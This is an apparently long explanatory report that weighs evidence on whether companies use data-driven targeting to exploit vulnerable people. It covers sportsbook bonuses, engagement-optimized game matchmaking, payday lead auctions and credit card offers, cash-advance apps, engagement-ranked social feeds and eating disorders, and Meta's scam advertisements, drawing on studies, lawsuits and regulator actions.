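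In March 2026, lawyers for the Public Health Advocacy Institute, a nonprofit, sued the same two companies in Philadelphia on behalf of two gamblers. The lawyers claim the companies intentionally use their products and VIP services to maximize addiction, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). FanDuel did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment for that article, which was about a video of the baseball star Bryce Harper made for a FanDuel VIP.

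A proposed class action in Massachusetts federal court followed the Times investigation. It alleges that DraftKings uses AI to identify vulnerable gamblers who tend to lose and then sends them promotions, according to Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges*.

These complaints are one side's allegations, and the Massachusetts suit shouldn't count as separate confirmation of the newspaper story because it makes the same accusation. The suits could still produce better evidence than journalism has. If they reach discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, the plaintiffs can ask for particular customers' scores and promotion records.

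Regulators have moved faster than the courts. On September 24, the Massachusetts Gaming Commission announced that it would question DraftKings about the Times report and told its staff to survey how every licensed sportsbook uses AI (Tupikova, 2026, *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report*). One commissioner called the report troubling but, like Kalani, noted that the same technology is common in other consumer businesses. The commission already had an AI working group, and in November 2025 it had commissioned a University of Nevada, Las Vegas study of how gambling companies use AI for marketing and for protecting players.

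Louisiana's regulator put off renewing DraftKings' five-year license on October 15 and gave the company a four-month permit while investigators look into the reports. Ohio's regulator has proposed limiting when betting apps can advertise to customers who have opted into responsible gambling tools. ProPublica's reporter had received such advertising. Pearson describes both steps. The Ohio rule wouldn't require anyone to prove what a model was used to detect, because using the tools is a sign that a customer wants to gamble less.

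### Matching players to keep them playing

Video game companies also hold detailed records of each customer, and they can personalize the game itself as well as the offers. In an online game, for example, the company chooses each player's opponent. Most matchmaking systems pair people of similar skill, on the theory that players enjoy a fair contest.

Zhengxing Chen, Su Xue and colleagues (2017), several of them at the game company Electronic Arts, proposed something different in *EOMM*, which stands for engagement optimized matchmaking. Their system predicts how likely each player is to stop playing after a win or a loss, based partly on the player's recent results. It then chooses the pairs that should lead the fewest people to stop. Leaving out draws, the expected number of quitters from matching players i and j is:

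quits(i, j) = P(i wins) × [qᵢ(win) + qⱼ(loss)] + P(j wins) × [qᵢ(loss) + qⱼ(win)]

Here qᵢ(win) is the chance that player i quits after winning, and the other terms are defined the same way. The system sums this quantity over all the pairs and looks for the arrangement with the lowest total.

Fair matches might not keep the most people playing. Suppose two strong players are on losing streaks and two weak players are on winning streaks. A player on a losing streak has a 10% chance of quitting after another loss and a 2% chance after a win. A player on a winning streak has a 4% chance of quitting after a loss and a 3% chance after another win.

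| How the four players are matched | Chance that the strong player wins | Expected quitters per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strong against strong, weak against weak | (even matches) | 0.19 |
| Each strong player against a weak one | 90% | 0.134 |

The unfair matches cut quitting by almost a third because they give easy wins to the players closest to giving up. Chen and colleagues proved that matching by skill is the best policy only under assumptions that real players rarely satisfy. In their simulations, which used data from an Electronic Arts game, their method kept more players than skill-based matching did.

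An easy win after a bad run is good for most players, but it reaches someone who has been meaning to go to bed just when they might have stopped. The system can't distinguish between these players because it predicts only that both are likely to leave. Chen and colleagues noted that a company could replace their objective with play time or spending, for example. A version that maximized spending could learn to use wins and losses much as a casino uses bonuses.

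*EOMM* describes a design tested in simulation and doesn't show that any company uses it on real players. Activision, which publishes *Call of Duty*, reported that when it gave skill less weight in matching some players in a 2024 live test, all but the most skilled tenth of them came back less often. That result doesn't contradict *EOMM*, which proposes unfair matches only at particular moments, but it suggests that fair matching already serves a company's interest in retention reasonably well.

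### Patents and practice in games

In *Unfair Play?* (2019), Daniel King, Paul Delfabbro and colleagues analyzed 13 patents for in-game purchasing systems. Some described systems that track players' behavior and adjust offers or prices to keep them spending. The patented systems offered players few protections such as a right to a refund. King and colleagues concluded that some of the systems could be unfair or exploitative under Australian consumer standards, and that adolescents and people with gaming problems might be especially exposed.

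The best-known patent of this type belongs to Activision, which received it in 2017. It describes matching a novice with an expert who uses an item the novice might then want to buy. After the purchase, the system could place the buyer in a match where the item works especially well, so that the buyer feels good about spending the money. Activision said that a research team had filed the patent independently of its game studios and that no game used it.

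Companies often patent ideas they never use, sometimes only to stop competitors from using them. In 2020, players sued Electronic Arts over a patent for adjusting a game's difficulty automatically, claiming that the company used it in sports games to sell more packs of random virtual athletes. They dropped the case in 2021, after the company gave their lawyers technical information and access to its engineers. Electronic Arts said the technology had never been in those games. A patent is therefore poor evidence that a company has used a technique on its customers. Nor does the lack of a patent show that a company doesn't use a technique, since it can keep its pricing model secret.

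Game companies run very large pricing experiments. *Quantity Discounts on a Virtual Good* (Steven Levitt, John List and colleagues, 2016) reports one in which the maker of *Candy Crush Saga* randomly varied bulk discounts for more than 14 million players. The discounts had very little effect on revenue. Random assignment is not personalization, but a company could use such results to look for the players who responded most.

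The evidence that in-game offers single out vulnerable players is weaker than the evidence for gambling. The loot box surveys show that people with gambling problems spend more, and the patents and *EOMM* show that companies know how to personalize for engagement or spending. But no published study shows that vulnerable players see different offers or prices from other players who have spent the same amount.

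### The records that would settle it

Researchers could answer most of these questions by linking the companies' promotion logs to a measure of harm. The logs would need to record every offer, the score that prompted it, and which customers the company had left out at random. The harm measure could combine answers to a screening questionnaire with signs such as failed deposits, canceled withdrawals and requests to be barred. It would have to cover the period before the offers, because the offers themselves might produce signs of harm.

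An investigator would then compare customers who had lost similar amounts. The table gives invented results for customers who each lost between $500 and $1,000 in the previous month.

| | No earlier signs of harm | Earlier signs of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Share whom the model chose for a bonus | 30% | 60% |
| Extra loss that the bonus caused | $10 | $70 |
| Serious new harm within six months, without the bonus | 1% | 8% |
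| Serious new harm within six months, with the bonus | 1% | 12% |

The first row would show that the system singles out vulnerable people, because spending can't explain the difference. The second row, taken from the randomized part of the log, would show why a system built to raise revenue had learned to do so. The last two rows would show that the bonuses caused harm. If both figures in the first row were 45%, the company would be selecting only heavy spenders, and the remaining rows would still show whether it was hurting some of them.

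A large company has enough customers for such a test. Detecting a rise in harm from 8% to 12% would take roughly 900 customers with signs of harm in each group, and DraftKings has millions of customers. Ethics is a bigger difficulty, since nobody should send bonuses to people who seem to be in trouble just to see what happens. But companies that have already run such tests for marketing could share the results, and a new trial could withhold bonuses that customers would otherwise have received.

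Bank records that customers agreed to share could show whether people who got no bonus from DraftKings moved their bets to FanDuel.

Lawmakers have already asked FanDuel for a rough version of this evidence. In the August letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office, they asked whether the company ever targets VIP promotions at bettors who are on a losing streak or cutting back. They also asked how many VIPs had tried to reduce their betting or close their accounts but received perks instead, and how many of them then kept betting.

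## Are targeted borrowers harmed? Payday loans and credit offers

Lending provides the best available test of whether borrowers end up better or worse off, because credit files also cover people whom lenders turned down, and economists have compared them with similar people who got loans. Outsiders can't see what happened to customers whom betting companies left off a bonus list, because the companies don't publish their names.

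### How a search becomes a loan offer

Someone who searches for "need money to pay bills" reveals a financial emergency. Upturn's *Led Astray* (2015) traces how marketers used searches like this to find customers for payday lenders. A marketer bought an advertisement beside the search results, sometimes for more than $10 a click. The advertisement led to a form that asked for contact details and almost always for bank account details, and marketers call a completed form a lead.

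Most websites with these forms didn't lend money. They passed each lead to a larger firm, which checked it and could buy more information about the applicant, such as estimated income or an approximate credit score. A scoring model could then predict how good a customer the person would be. The firm auctioned payday leads for as much as $200 each, often within seconds. Buyers could set filters in advance, for example to bid only on 40-year-olds in Georgia who earned less than $30,000.

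The auction could steer applicants toward expensive loans. Suppose one lender expects to earn $60 from an applicant and another expects $250, because it charges more and its borrowers often renew. The second lender can outbid the first. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Addendum to the provisional findings* (2014) reported that lead sellers in Britain typically sold to the highest bidder, and that lenders with cheaper loans might not be able to bid as much. The 25 lead sellers in its sample sold more than 9 million leads to payday lenders in 2013, at prices from about £2 to more than £280.

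Lead sellers told the authority that customers used them knowingly, to avoid applying to one lender after another. But only 3% of the sellers' 125 main websites had a clear statement, before customers entered their details, that the company was a broker and not a lender.

Upturn also searched from internet addresses in Pennsylvania, New York and Vermont, which have strict payday lending laws. It saw payday loan advertisements, and the websites almost always accepted its test applications. Upturn didn't supply valid bank details, so the test doesn't show that a lender would have made the loans. Google's policy at the time allowed payday loan advertisements only beside searches for "payday loan" or similar terms, but Upturn saw them beside "i need money to pay my rent". Google banned payday loan advertisements the following year.

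Blue Global, an Arizona company, collected more than 15 million loan applications and promised to find each applicant the best terms. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the company sold the applications, including Social Security numbers, to the first buyer willing to pay. According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Settles With Lead Generation Firm For Illegally Selling Consumer Data*, the FTC alleged that Blue Global sold 26% of the applications to non-lenders and less than 2% to lenders. The company settled, but the agency suspended the $104 million judgment because Blue Global couldn't pay.

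In a similar case, ITMedia agreed to pay $1.5 million in 2022. The FTC alleged that 84% of the applications it had collected since 2016 went to marketers, debt relief sellers and other companies instead of lenders. In both cases, applicants who needed money gave their bank details to strangers, which raised their risk of fraud. That harm doesn't depend on whether payday loans are good for people.

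### Credit card offers and education

British payday lenders mostly charged every customer the same price, so they used their data to decide who got a loan but not its terms. Credit card companies also vary the terms. Ru and Schoar (2020), in *Do Credit Card Companies Screen for Behavioral Biases?*, studied more than 1.3 million card offers mailed to American households between 1999 and 2016. They used software to extract the terms from scanned letters, along with each term's page and type size.

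The main analysis covers offers sent before 2008. It compares households with different levels of education after adjusting for income, age, family, state and card company.

| Feature of the offer | Average | Households with a graduate degree, compared with those below high school |
|---|---|---|
| Late fee | $33.19 | $0.65 lower |
| Fee for exceeding the credit limit | $30.16 | $1.18 lower |
| Low introductory interest rate | 44% of offers | 4.8 percentage points less likely |
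| Late fee mentioned on the front page | 6% of offers | 2.6 percentage points more likely |

Less educated households therefore tended to get offers with low introductory rates and slightly higher fees later, with those fees mentioned less prominently. The back pages of their letters also used more difficult language. This is what the theory of naive customers predicts, but the differences in fees are small. Someone who paid late four times a year would pay an extra $2.60. The low introductory rate could matter more if it persuades people to borrow and they then pay late fees they hadn't expected.

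Ru and Schoar give two reasons to doubt another possible explanation, that people who are short of cash prefer cards that put off the costs. They argue that a company serving such customers would have no reason to hide the later fees. They also found that, after accounting for education, richer households and those with better credit scores got more of the delayed fees, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

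Ru and Schoar found that some credit offers were worse than another offer on all 14 terms they measured, and that the least educated households received more of these worse offers. Because they compared households of the same demographic type, some people who got the worse offer may never have seen the better one.

Card companies also seem to limit these tactics when customers might default. Ru and Schoar looked at states that raised unemployment benefits by at least 10% in a year, which made it easier for people who lost their jobs to keep paying their debts. Offers with low introductory rates became 12 percentage points more common, and late fees rose by about 90 cents. The shift toward delayed fees was stronger in offers to less educated households. The higher benefits may have made it safer for companies to send people worse offers.

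Seok and Wang (2021), in *Inferring Financial Sophistication*, found no evidence that lenders consider customers' financial sophistication when setting initial interest rates or credit limits. They classed borrowers as sophisticated if they used a particular strategy for moving balances between cards. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Ru and Schoar didn't find a steady relationship between education and regular interest rates either. Ru and Schoar found differences mainly in fees and presentation, and Seok and Wang's sophisticated borrowers did pay lower fees.

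Mailings show what companies offered, but not how much it cost the people who accepted. Data on store credit cards suggest that late fees can fall unevenly. *Behavioral Cross-Selling* (Robinson, Russel and Shi, 2025) reports that, in credit bureau data, these cards held 17% of card balances but accounted for 45% of missed minimum payments, which trigger late fees. At several large US retailers, direct revenue from card partnerships exceeds total operating income. A store can earn this money without personalization by offering its card to everyone at the checkout.

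### The cost of repeat borrowing

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises US consumer lenders, obtained records of more than 12 million loans from storefront payday lenders in 30 states. In *Data Point*, Burke, Lanning and colleagues (2014) used these records to track what borrowers did after a first loan. They counted a loan as renewed if the borrower extended it for another fee or borrowed again within 14 days of repaying it.

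In the CFPB's data, borrowers renewed more than 80% of loans, even though 36% of new borrowing episodes ended when the borrower repaid the first loan. The renewal rate is high because long episodes contain many loans, and all but the last are renewed. Only 15% of episodes lasted for ten loans or more, but they contained half of all loans. Fees rise with the number of loans, so these episodes probably produced roughly half of the lenders' fee income too.

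According to the CFPB, a typical payday loan was $350 for two weeks. At the usual fee of $15 per $100 borrowed, each renewal costs another $52.50 without reducing the debt.

| Loans in a row | Weeks in debt | Total fees | Total paid, including the $350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $52.50 | $402.50 |
| 2 | 4 | $105.00 | $455.00 |
| 7 | 14 | $367.50 | $717.50 |
| 10 | 20 | $525.00 | $875.00 |

The annual rate is about 391% in every row, so a borrower can't use it to predict whether they will pay $52.50 in fees or $525. The total depends on how many times they renew. By the seventh loan, the fees exceed the amount borrowed, and the CFPB found that more than 60% of loans belonged to episodes of seven or more loans.

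A borrower who repaid $35 of the debt each time would pay about $289 in fees over ten loans instead of $525. Few borrowers reduced their debt this way. In more than 80% of episodes with at least one renewal, the last loan was at least as large as the first. Borrowers who were paid monthly, most of whom received government benefits such as Social Security, were especially likely to stay in debt. More than 40% of loans to this group were part of episodes that continued through the end of the year of data.

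Estimates of how many payday loans people take out depend heavily on which borrowers are counted. Richard Cordray, then the CFPB's director, said in *Prepared Remarks of Richard Cordray on the Payday/DAP Study Press Call* that the median borrower took out ten loans in a year and paid $458 in fees. That sample included only people who had a loan in the first month, many of whom were already in a long borrowing episode. Among people starting a new episode, Burke and colleagues found a median of six loans over 11 months. Both figures leave out loans from other lenders.

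Lenders depend on repeat borrowers, but the records don't show whether lenders targeted people who were likely to renew their loans, or whether those people would have been better off without them.

### What happens to people who get a loan

The CFPB's *Online Payday Loan Payments* (2016) reports that, in bank records from 2011 and 2012, 23% of online payday borrowers' accounts had closed by the end of an 18-month period, compared with 6% of accounts generally. But people who take out payday loans are often already in financial trouble, so the loans may not have caused the difference.

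Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt (2018), in *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?*, used a better comparison. They had records of nearly every British payday loan made in 2012 and 2013, matched to borrowers' credit files. Lenders scored applicants and rejected those below a cut-off. Applicants didn't know the cut-off, so those just above it should be almost identical to those just below, except that more of the higher-scoring group got a loan.

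Some rejected applicants borrowed elsewhere, and some who passed the cut-off failed later checks. Scoring just above the cut-off therefore raised the chance of getting a loan within a week by 45 percentage points, not 100. To estimate the effect of a loan, the researchers adjusted for this by dividing the difference in outcomes at the cut-off by 0.45. For example, if missed payments were 14 percentage points higher just above the cut-off, the estimated effect would be 14 ÷ 0.45, or about 31 points.

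The researchers found that taking out a payday loan raised the chance of missing a payment on other debts six to twelve months later by 31 percentage points, an increase of about two-thirds. Borrowers also became a third more likely to exceed their overdraft limits, and their balances on other debts rose by about 65%. For the first two or three months, though, before they had to repay the loan, they were slightly less likely to default or exceed an overdraft limit.

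These results apply to first-time applicants whom lenders considered barely worth accepting, not to the customers for whom lenders would bid the most in a lead auction. People with better scores seemed to suffer less, though that comparison is less reliable. The effects may have changed since 2015, when Britain capped prices and limited renewals.

Credit files also don't record what borrowers did with the money. Someone who used a loan to repair a car and kept a job as a result might consider that worth a missed card payment. Adair Morse's *Payday Lenders: Heroes or Villains?* (2011) compares Californian communities after natural disasters, when quick cash is especially valuable. Paige Skiba and Jeremy Tobacman used American lenders' approval cut-offs to study bankruptcy, and later studied credit scores with Neil Bhutta. Scott Carrell and Jonathan Zinman, and separately Susan Carter and William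 Skimmyhorn, studied US military personnel, whose postings determine whether they live near payday lenders.

| Study | Comparison | Effect of payday loans or access to them |
|---|---|---|
| Gathergood and colleagues | British applicants near lenders' cut-offs | 31 points more likely to miss a payment on other debts |
| Skiba and Tobacman | American applicants near a cut-off | More bankruptcies |
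| Bhutta, Skiba and Tobacman | American applicants near a cut-off | No significant effect on credit scores |
| Morse | Disaster areas with and without payday lenders | 1.0 to 1.3 fewer foreclosures per 1,000 homes, out of an increase of 4.5 |
| Carrell and Zinman | Military postings with and without access | Some decline in job performance |
| Carter and Skimmyhorn | Military postings with and without access | No effect found |

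The results differ partly because the studies address different questions. A lender can help a community after a wildfire and still harm someone who borrows every month to pay the rent. The harm also depends on what borrowers would do without payday loans. Gathergood and colleagues cite American research in which people whose states banned the loans bounced checks, used expensive overdrafts or missed payments instead. In Britain, getting a payday loan led people to take on more credit of other kinds, possibly because lead sellers passed an applicant's details to several lenders.

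There is strong evidence that payday loans harm marginal online borrowers who resemble the British applicants, but it doesn't support the claim that the loans harm every borrower.

### How well borrowers predict their own borrowing

Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse (2011), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing*, tested whether borrowers considered the full cost of their loans. A national payday chain gave customers their cash in envelopes, some of which compared the dollar fees that would add up over three months on a payday loan with those on a credit card. Customers who received this comparison borrowed about 11% less over the next four months. Some people had evidently not thought through the cost of renewing, but most of the borrowing continued.

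Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, asked payday borrowers to predict whether they would borrow again, then compared the predictions with what the borrowers did. They worked with a large lender and 1,205 borrowers at 41 of its Indiana stores, according to J-PAL's *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions*. The quarter of borrowers with the least experience of payday loans underestimated their future borrowing, while the rest predicted theirs correctly on average.

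The researchers had also asked 103 experts on payday lending and behavioral economics, who thought the average borrower would be far too optimistic about getting out of debt. But most of these borrowers knew what usually happened, which counts against the view that lenders profit mainly by deceiving people about how long they will owe money.

Allcott and colleagues offered borrowers a reward for staying out of payday debt and measured how much they valued it. Suppose the reward is $100, and a borrower has a 30% chance of earning it if she doesn't try any harder and a 50% chance if the reward motivates her. If she cares only about the money, the offer is worth at most $50 to her. If she would give up $60 for it, she must also value the push to borrow less. Borrowers paid a significant premium of this kind. The researchers interpret this as a sign that borrowers expected to borrow more than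 they wanted to.

Like Mollie, the hotel reservationist who knew she would lose at slot machines, a borrower can correctly expect to renew a loan six times and still wish she wouldn't. Better disclosure would help her little because she already knows what the loan will cost.

The least experienced quarter of borrowers did misjudge their future borrowing, and Gathergood and colleagues found harm among people applying for their first payday loan. A lender that wanted customers who underestimate the cost could look for people with no history of payday borrowing, without asking anyone about their expectations. Borrowers' predictions can also be correct on average when individuals are wrong, because one borrower's pessimism offsets another's optimism. Predicting another loan is also easier than predicting that it will cause a missed credit card payment.

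Marginal Revolution's *Banning Payday Loans Harms Borrowers* (2021) presented the study as showing that most common regulations make borrowers worse off. In the researchers' model, a ban does reduce borrowers' welfare compared with existing rules, because it also takes loans away from people who benefit from them. But limits on repeat borrowing might help by getting people to repay sooner, as they originally wanted to.

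### Cash-advance apps

Many people who might once have visited a payday lender now use apps such as Dave, Cleo and MoneyLion. An app typically connects to the user's bank account, so it can detect when paychecks arrive and balances run low. It advances a small sum, often $100 or less, and takes the money back on payday. Most advances carry no stated interest, but the companies have earned money from subscriptions, tips and fees for instant delivery.

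Suppose a user gets a $100 advance one week before payday, pays $5 for instant delivery and leaves a $3 tip. The $8 works out to an annual rate of about 417%, slightly higher than the rate on a typical payday loan. The CFPB reported in 2024 that workers who got advances through their employers took out an average of 27 a year. Someone who paid $8 each time would spend $216 a year.

Recent cases have focused on what the companies told their users. The FTC sued Dave in November 2024, alleging among other things that the app led people to believe their tips would pay for children's meals when most of the money went to Dave. In March 2025, Cleo agreed to pay $17 million to settle allegations that it misled people about how much money they could get and how quickly. New York's attorney general sued DailyPay and MoneyLion the following month, arguing that their advances were illegal high-interest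 loans.

The New York cases depend on whether an advance is a loan and whether a voluntary tip is interest. In December 2025, the CFPB decided that some advances repaid through payroll are not credit under the federal law that requires lenders to disclose an annual rate. A worker can therefore take such an advance every payday without seeing the annual rate that a payday lender must disclose.

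## Does it take intent? Feeds and advertisements ranked by predicted engagement

A lender makes someone an offer a few times a year, while a social media company decides what a user will see next hundreds of times a day and leaves nearly all of those decisions to a formula. Feeds could therefore treat vulnerable people differently even if no one at the company chose that.

### How a feed chooses the next video

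The formula typically predicts several things a user might do with a post, gives each a weight and adds them up:

score = (w₁ × chance of a like) + (w₂ × chance of a comment) + (w₃ × expected watch time)

The company sets the weights, and a model makes the predictions from what the user and similar users did before. In 2021, Ben Smith of The New York Times described a simplified formula of this kind from an internal TikTok document. TikTok's stated goals included getting users to come back and spend more time. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* points out that the formula matters more on TikTok than on most older platforms, where users have more control because they choose accounts to follow.

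Suppose an app gives a video one point for each second it predicts a teenager will watch, plus 30 points multiplied by the chance that she will like it. It predicts that she will watch a dog video for 8 seconds, with a 10% chance of a like, so that video scores 11. It predicts that she will watch a dieting video for 20 seconds, with a 1% chance of a like, so that one scores 20.3. The app shows her the dieting video because she lingers on such videos, even though she almost never likes them.

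The app then changes her feed based on what she watches. Suppose dieting videos start at 10% of her feed, and the app divides each day's feed among topics in proportion to the time she spent on them the day before.

| Share of the feed about dieting | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She watches dieting videos twice as long as others | 10% | 18% | 31% | 47% | 64% | 78% |
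| She watches them 10% longer than others | 10% | 11% | 12% | 13% | 14% | 15% |

Her interest is the same on day 6 as on day 1, but the feed changes because the app applies her preference again each day to a feed that already reflects it. Real feeds mix in other topics, so the share would probably grow more slowly and level off. The app can't determine from watch time whether she has anorexia, is studying to be a dietitian, or is watching in horror.

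### Feeds of people with eating disorders

In *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024) checked whether real feeds differ in this way. They analyzed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders, most of whom had anorexia, and 49 healthy people. The first group's feeds contained 335% more dieting videos, 146% more videos about appearance and 142% more about exercise. The gap was widest for what the researchers called toxic eating disorder videos, at more than 4,000%, though a percentage that large usually means the comparison group saw almost none.

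Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, found a similar pattern in its own research, according to Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025). Its researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–2024 school year, then sampled the posts those teenagers saw over three months. Among the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, 10.5% of the posts showed prominent body parts, judged people's bodies or concerned disordered eating. For the others, the figure was 3.3%, according to 段's Chinese summary of the Reuters report. Posts about adult themes, risky behavior, violence and suffering made up 27% of what the first group saw, nearly twice the share for other teenagers.

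Meta's researchers warned that the study didn't prove Instagram had caused the bad feelings, and that some teenagers might have looked for these posts. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that the company was trying to align what teenagers see with a PG-13 film rating.

Both studies are good evidence that vulnerable people get different feeds. Neither compared vulnerable users with healthy people who had watched the same videos for just as long, so the difference could come entirely from viewing history. The feed would then be responding to users' behavior, as it does for everyone, but that behavior might be a symptom of the illness.

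### What users look for and what they are sent

A person with an eating disorder may search for dieting videos, which would account for some of the difference. The experiences of people in recovery are more informative, because many are trying to avoid such videos. Researchers from Loughborough, Bristol and Melbourne interviewed 31 British adults with current or past eating disorders, many of whom used social media to look for help with recovery. According to Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people*, the participants repeatedly got weight-loss and beauty posts anyway, though they also found support on the same platforms. For *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 young people about similar experiences on TikTok. Interviews like these can't show how common the experience is, and people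 may notice unwelcome posts more than welcome ones.

Studies using test accounts don't rely on users' memories, since researchers decide what each account does. For *Deadly by Design* (2022), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened a pair of TikTok accounts in each of four countries and registered them as 13-year-olds. One account in each pair had "loseweight" in its username. On both accounts, the researchers paused on and liked videos about body image and mental health. The "loseweight" accounts received about three times as many harmful videos as the others, and 12 times as many about self-harm and suicide. The difference is larger than the accounts' scripted behavior would explain, but with only eight accounts, a few unusual feeds could produce much of it. TikTok objected that the accounts didn't behave like real users.

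*#ForYou?* reports an experiment that bears on whether the extra videos do harm. Young women watched either videos promoting anorexia or neutral TikTok videos for less than ten minutes. Body satisfaction fell in both groups, but more among those who saw the anorexia videos. The experiment measured a change over minutes, and months of such videos might have a larger effect, or none if viewers get used to them.

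Meta could test more directly whether teenagers who feel bad about their bodies seek out posts about bodies or whether the feed pushes those posts to them. It could give a random half of these teenagers a feed ranked without using how long they linger on such posts, while leaving search unchanged. If the two halves ended up seeing nearly the same number of these posts, the teenagers were mostly finding them on their own.

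### Watching more than one wants to

Even a user who seeks out a video may wish they hadn't watched it. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested how well engagement predicts what people say they want. In February 2023, they collected tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for 806 users and the most recent tweets from accounts those users followed, then asked the users about both.

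The users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, which supports the companies' claim that ranking gives people what they like. But they didn't prefer its political choices. Of the political tweets it chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed, and users said the algorithm's choices made them feel worse about their political opponents. The difference is modest, and the study concerned politics rather than vulnerable users, but it shows that people can respond more to posts they don't especially want.

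In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated how much app use people would rather avoid. They recruited about 2,000 American smartphone users and let some of them set daily limits on their own apps. They didn't pay this group to use the limits, and people with perfect self-control wouldn't need them, yet the group used Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and a few other tempting apps 16% less. The researchers paid another group to cut back for about three weeks. It still used these apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that part of the use was habit.

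Allcott, Gentzkow and Song put these results into an economic model and attributed 31% of social media use to self-control problems, or about 46 minutes a day for someone who spends two and a half hours on these apps. The estimate depends on the model, and people who join a study of screen time may be more worried about theirs than most. It also covers all the reasons people overuse their phones, so ranking may account for only a small part of the 46 minutes. But it suggests that the impulsive scrolling in Kleinberg and colleagues' model is common among ordinary users as well as those with an illness.

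### Experiments that found little effect

The largest tests of feed ranking found that it had little effect on people's political attitudes. In the three months around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw different posts, but their political attitudes hardly changed. In another experiment in the same project, Brendan Nyhan, Jaime Settle and colleagues (2023) cut the posts that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on their attitudes.

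These results count heavily against the idea that a feed can steer the average adult's views at will. But Meta made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, as Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024, so the ranked feed in the comparison may have been milder than usual. Removing a ranked feed may also fail to undo its earlier effects. In a later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found that turning the algorithm on moved some users' political views to the right but turning it off didn't move them back, partly because users kept following accounts they had found through it.

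The main weakness of these experiments as evidence about vulnerable users is that they measured average effects on political attitudes. If a ranked feed lowered wellbeing by 10 points on a 100-point scale for 3% of users and didn't affect the rest, the average would fall by 0.3 points, which an experiment on 20,000 people would probably miss. In a study of about 35,000 people, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid some participants to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and found a small average improvement in mood. On Instagram, the improvement came mainly from women under 25. Because these participants left the platform altogether, the improvement may have had nothing to do with ranking.

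### Selling scams to the people who click

Scam advertisements are a simpler case. Someone may still want dieting videos after thinking it over, but nobody who knew an investment was fake would want to lose money on it. The platform also earns money from each click, without having to keep the user scrolling.

Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram compete in an automated auction for each ad space. The platform multiplies what an advertiser will pay for a response by the predicted chance that the user will respond, then adjusts for the ad's quality. Suppose a shoe shop bids $1 per click and a scammer bids $2. Everyone has a 1% chance of clicking on the shoe ad. Most people have a 0.6% chance of clicking on the scam, but someone who has clicked on scams before has a 3% chance.

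| Value in the auction | Shoe advertisement | Scam advertisement | Scam, if its bid counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | 1.0 cents | 1.2 cents | 0.6 cents |
| Someone who has clicked on scams | 1.0 cents | 6.0 cents | 3.0 cents |

In the last column, the platform penalizes suspicious advertisers. The penalty keeps the scam away from most users, but the person most likely to fall for it still sees it. If the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won, the scammer's price for that person's click rises from 33 cents to 67 cents, so the platform earns twice as much from the click.

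Meta used a penalty of roughly this kind, according to internal documents that Reuters obtained. It banned advertisers only when it was at least 95% certain they were committing fraud, and charged higher rates to suspected fraudsters below that threshold (PPC Land, *Meta charged suspected fraudsters premium rates while earning billions from scam ads*). In late 2024 the company projected that about 10% of its annual revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods (Gulf Times, *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*, a reprint of the Reuters investigation). Meta also estimated that its users saw 15 billion scam advertisements a day.

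The documents showed that the platforms aimed these scam advertisements at users likely to click on them, according to Ars Technica's *Bombshell report exposes how Meta relied on scam ad profits* (2025). Meta's ordinary personalization would do this without any special instruction, since it treats a click on a scam as a sign of interest in investing. Reuters didn't publish figures for how many more scams these users saw, so its report is better evidence of the mechanism than of the size of the effect.

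Stone, the Meta spokesman, said the documents gave a selective picture and that the 10% estimate was too high because it included many legitimate advertisements. He also said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen 58% in 18 months, a figure that heise online's *Meta Earns Billions from Fraudulent Advertising* repeats. The fall may well reflect fewer scams, but people could also have given up on reporting them.

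Several scam victims have sued Meta. *Meta steered crypto scam victims toward fake recovery ads* (Richards, 2026) describes a complaint filed in November 2026, in which Sean Evans alleges that Meta showed scam victims advertisements for fake services offering to recover their lost money. If so, being defrauded once made people targets for a second fraud. *Meta sued over crypto fraud* (Kitson, 2026) describes a September suit by three other users, who accuse Meta of helping to create and target the advertisements. Meta has done well in such cases so far. A federal judge dismissed one over real estate scams in June, and another dismissed two over stock scams, at least for now, because federal securities law barred the claims. In another suit, Meta argued that its terms of service don't promise "the impossible task" of keeping every misleading advertisement from users, according to *Meta Pushes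 Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (MediaPost, 2026).

### What the companies knew

In 2017, The Australian newspaper reported on a leaked document in which Facebook staff described to advertisers how the company could tell from posts, photos and other activity when teenagers felt "insecure", "worthless" or in need of a confidence boost. Facebook replied that it had no tools for targeting people by emotional state and had never used the analysis to target advertisements. It said the research used anonymous, combined data and hadn't gone through its usual review.

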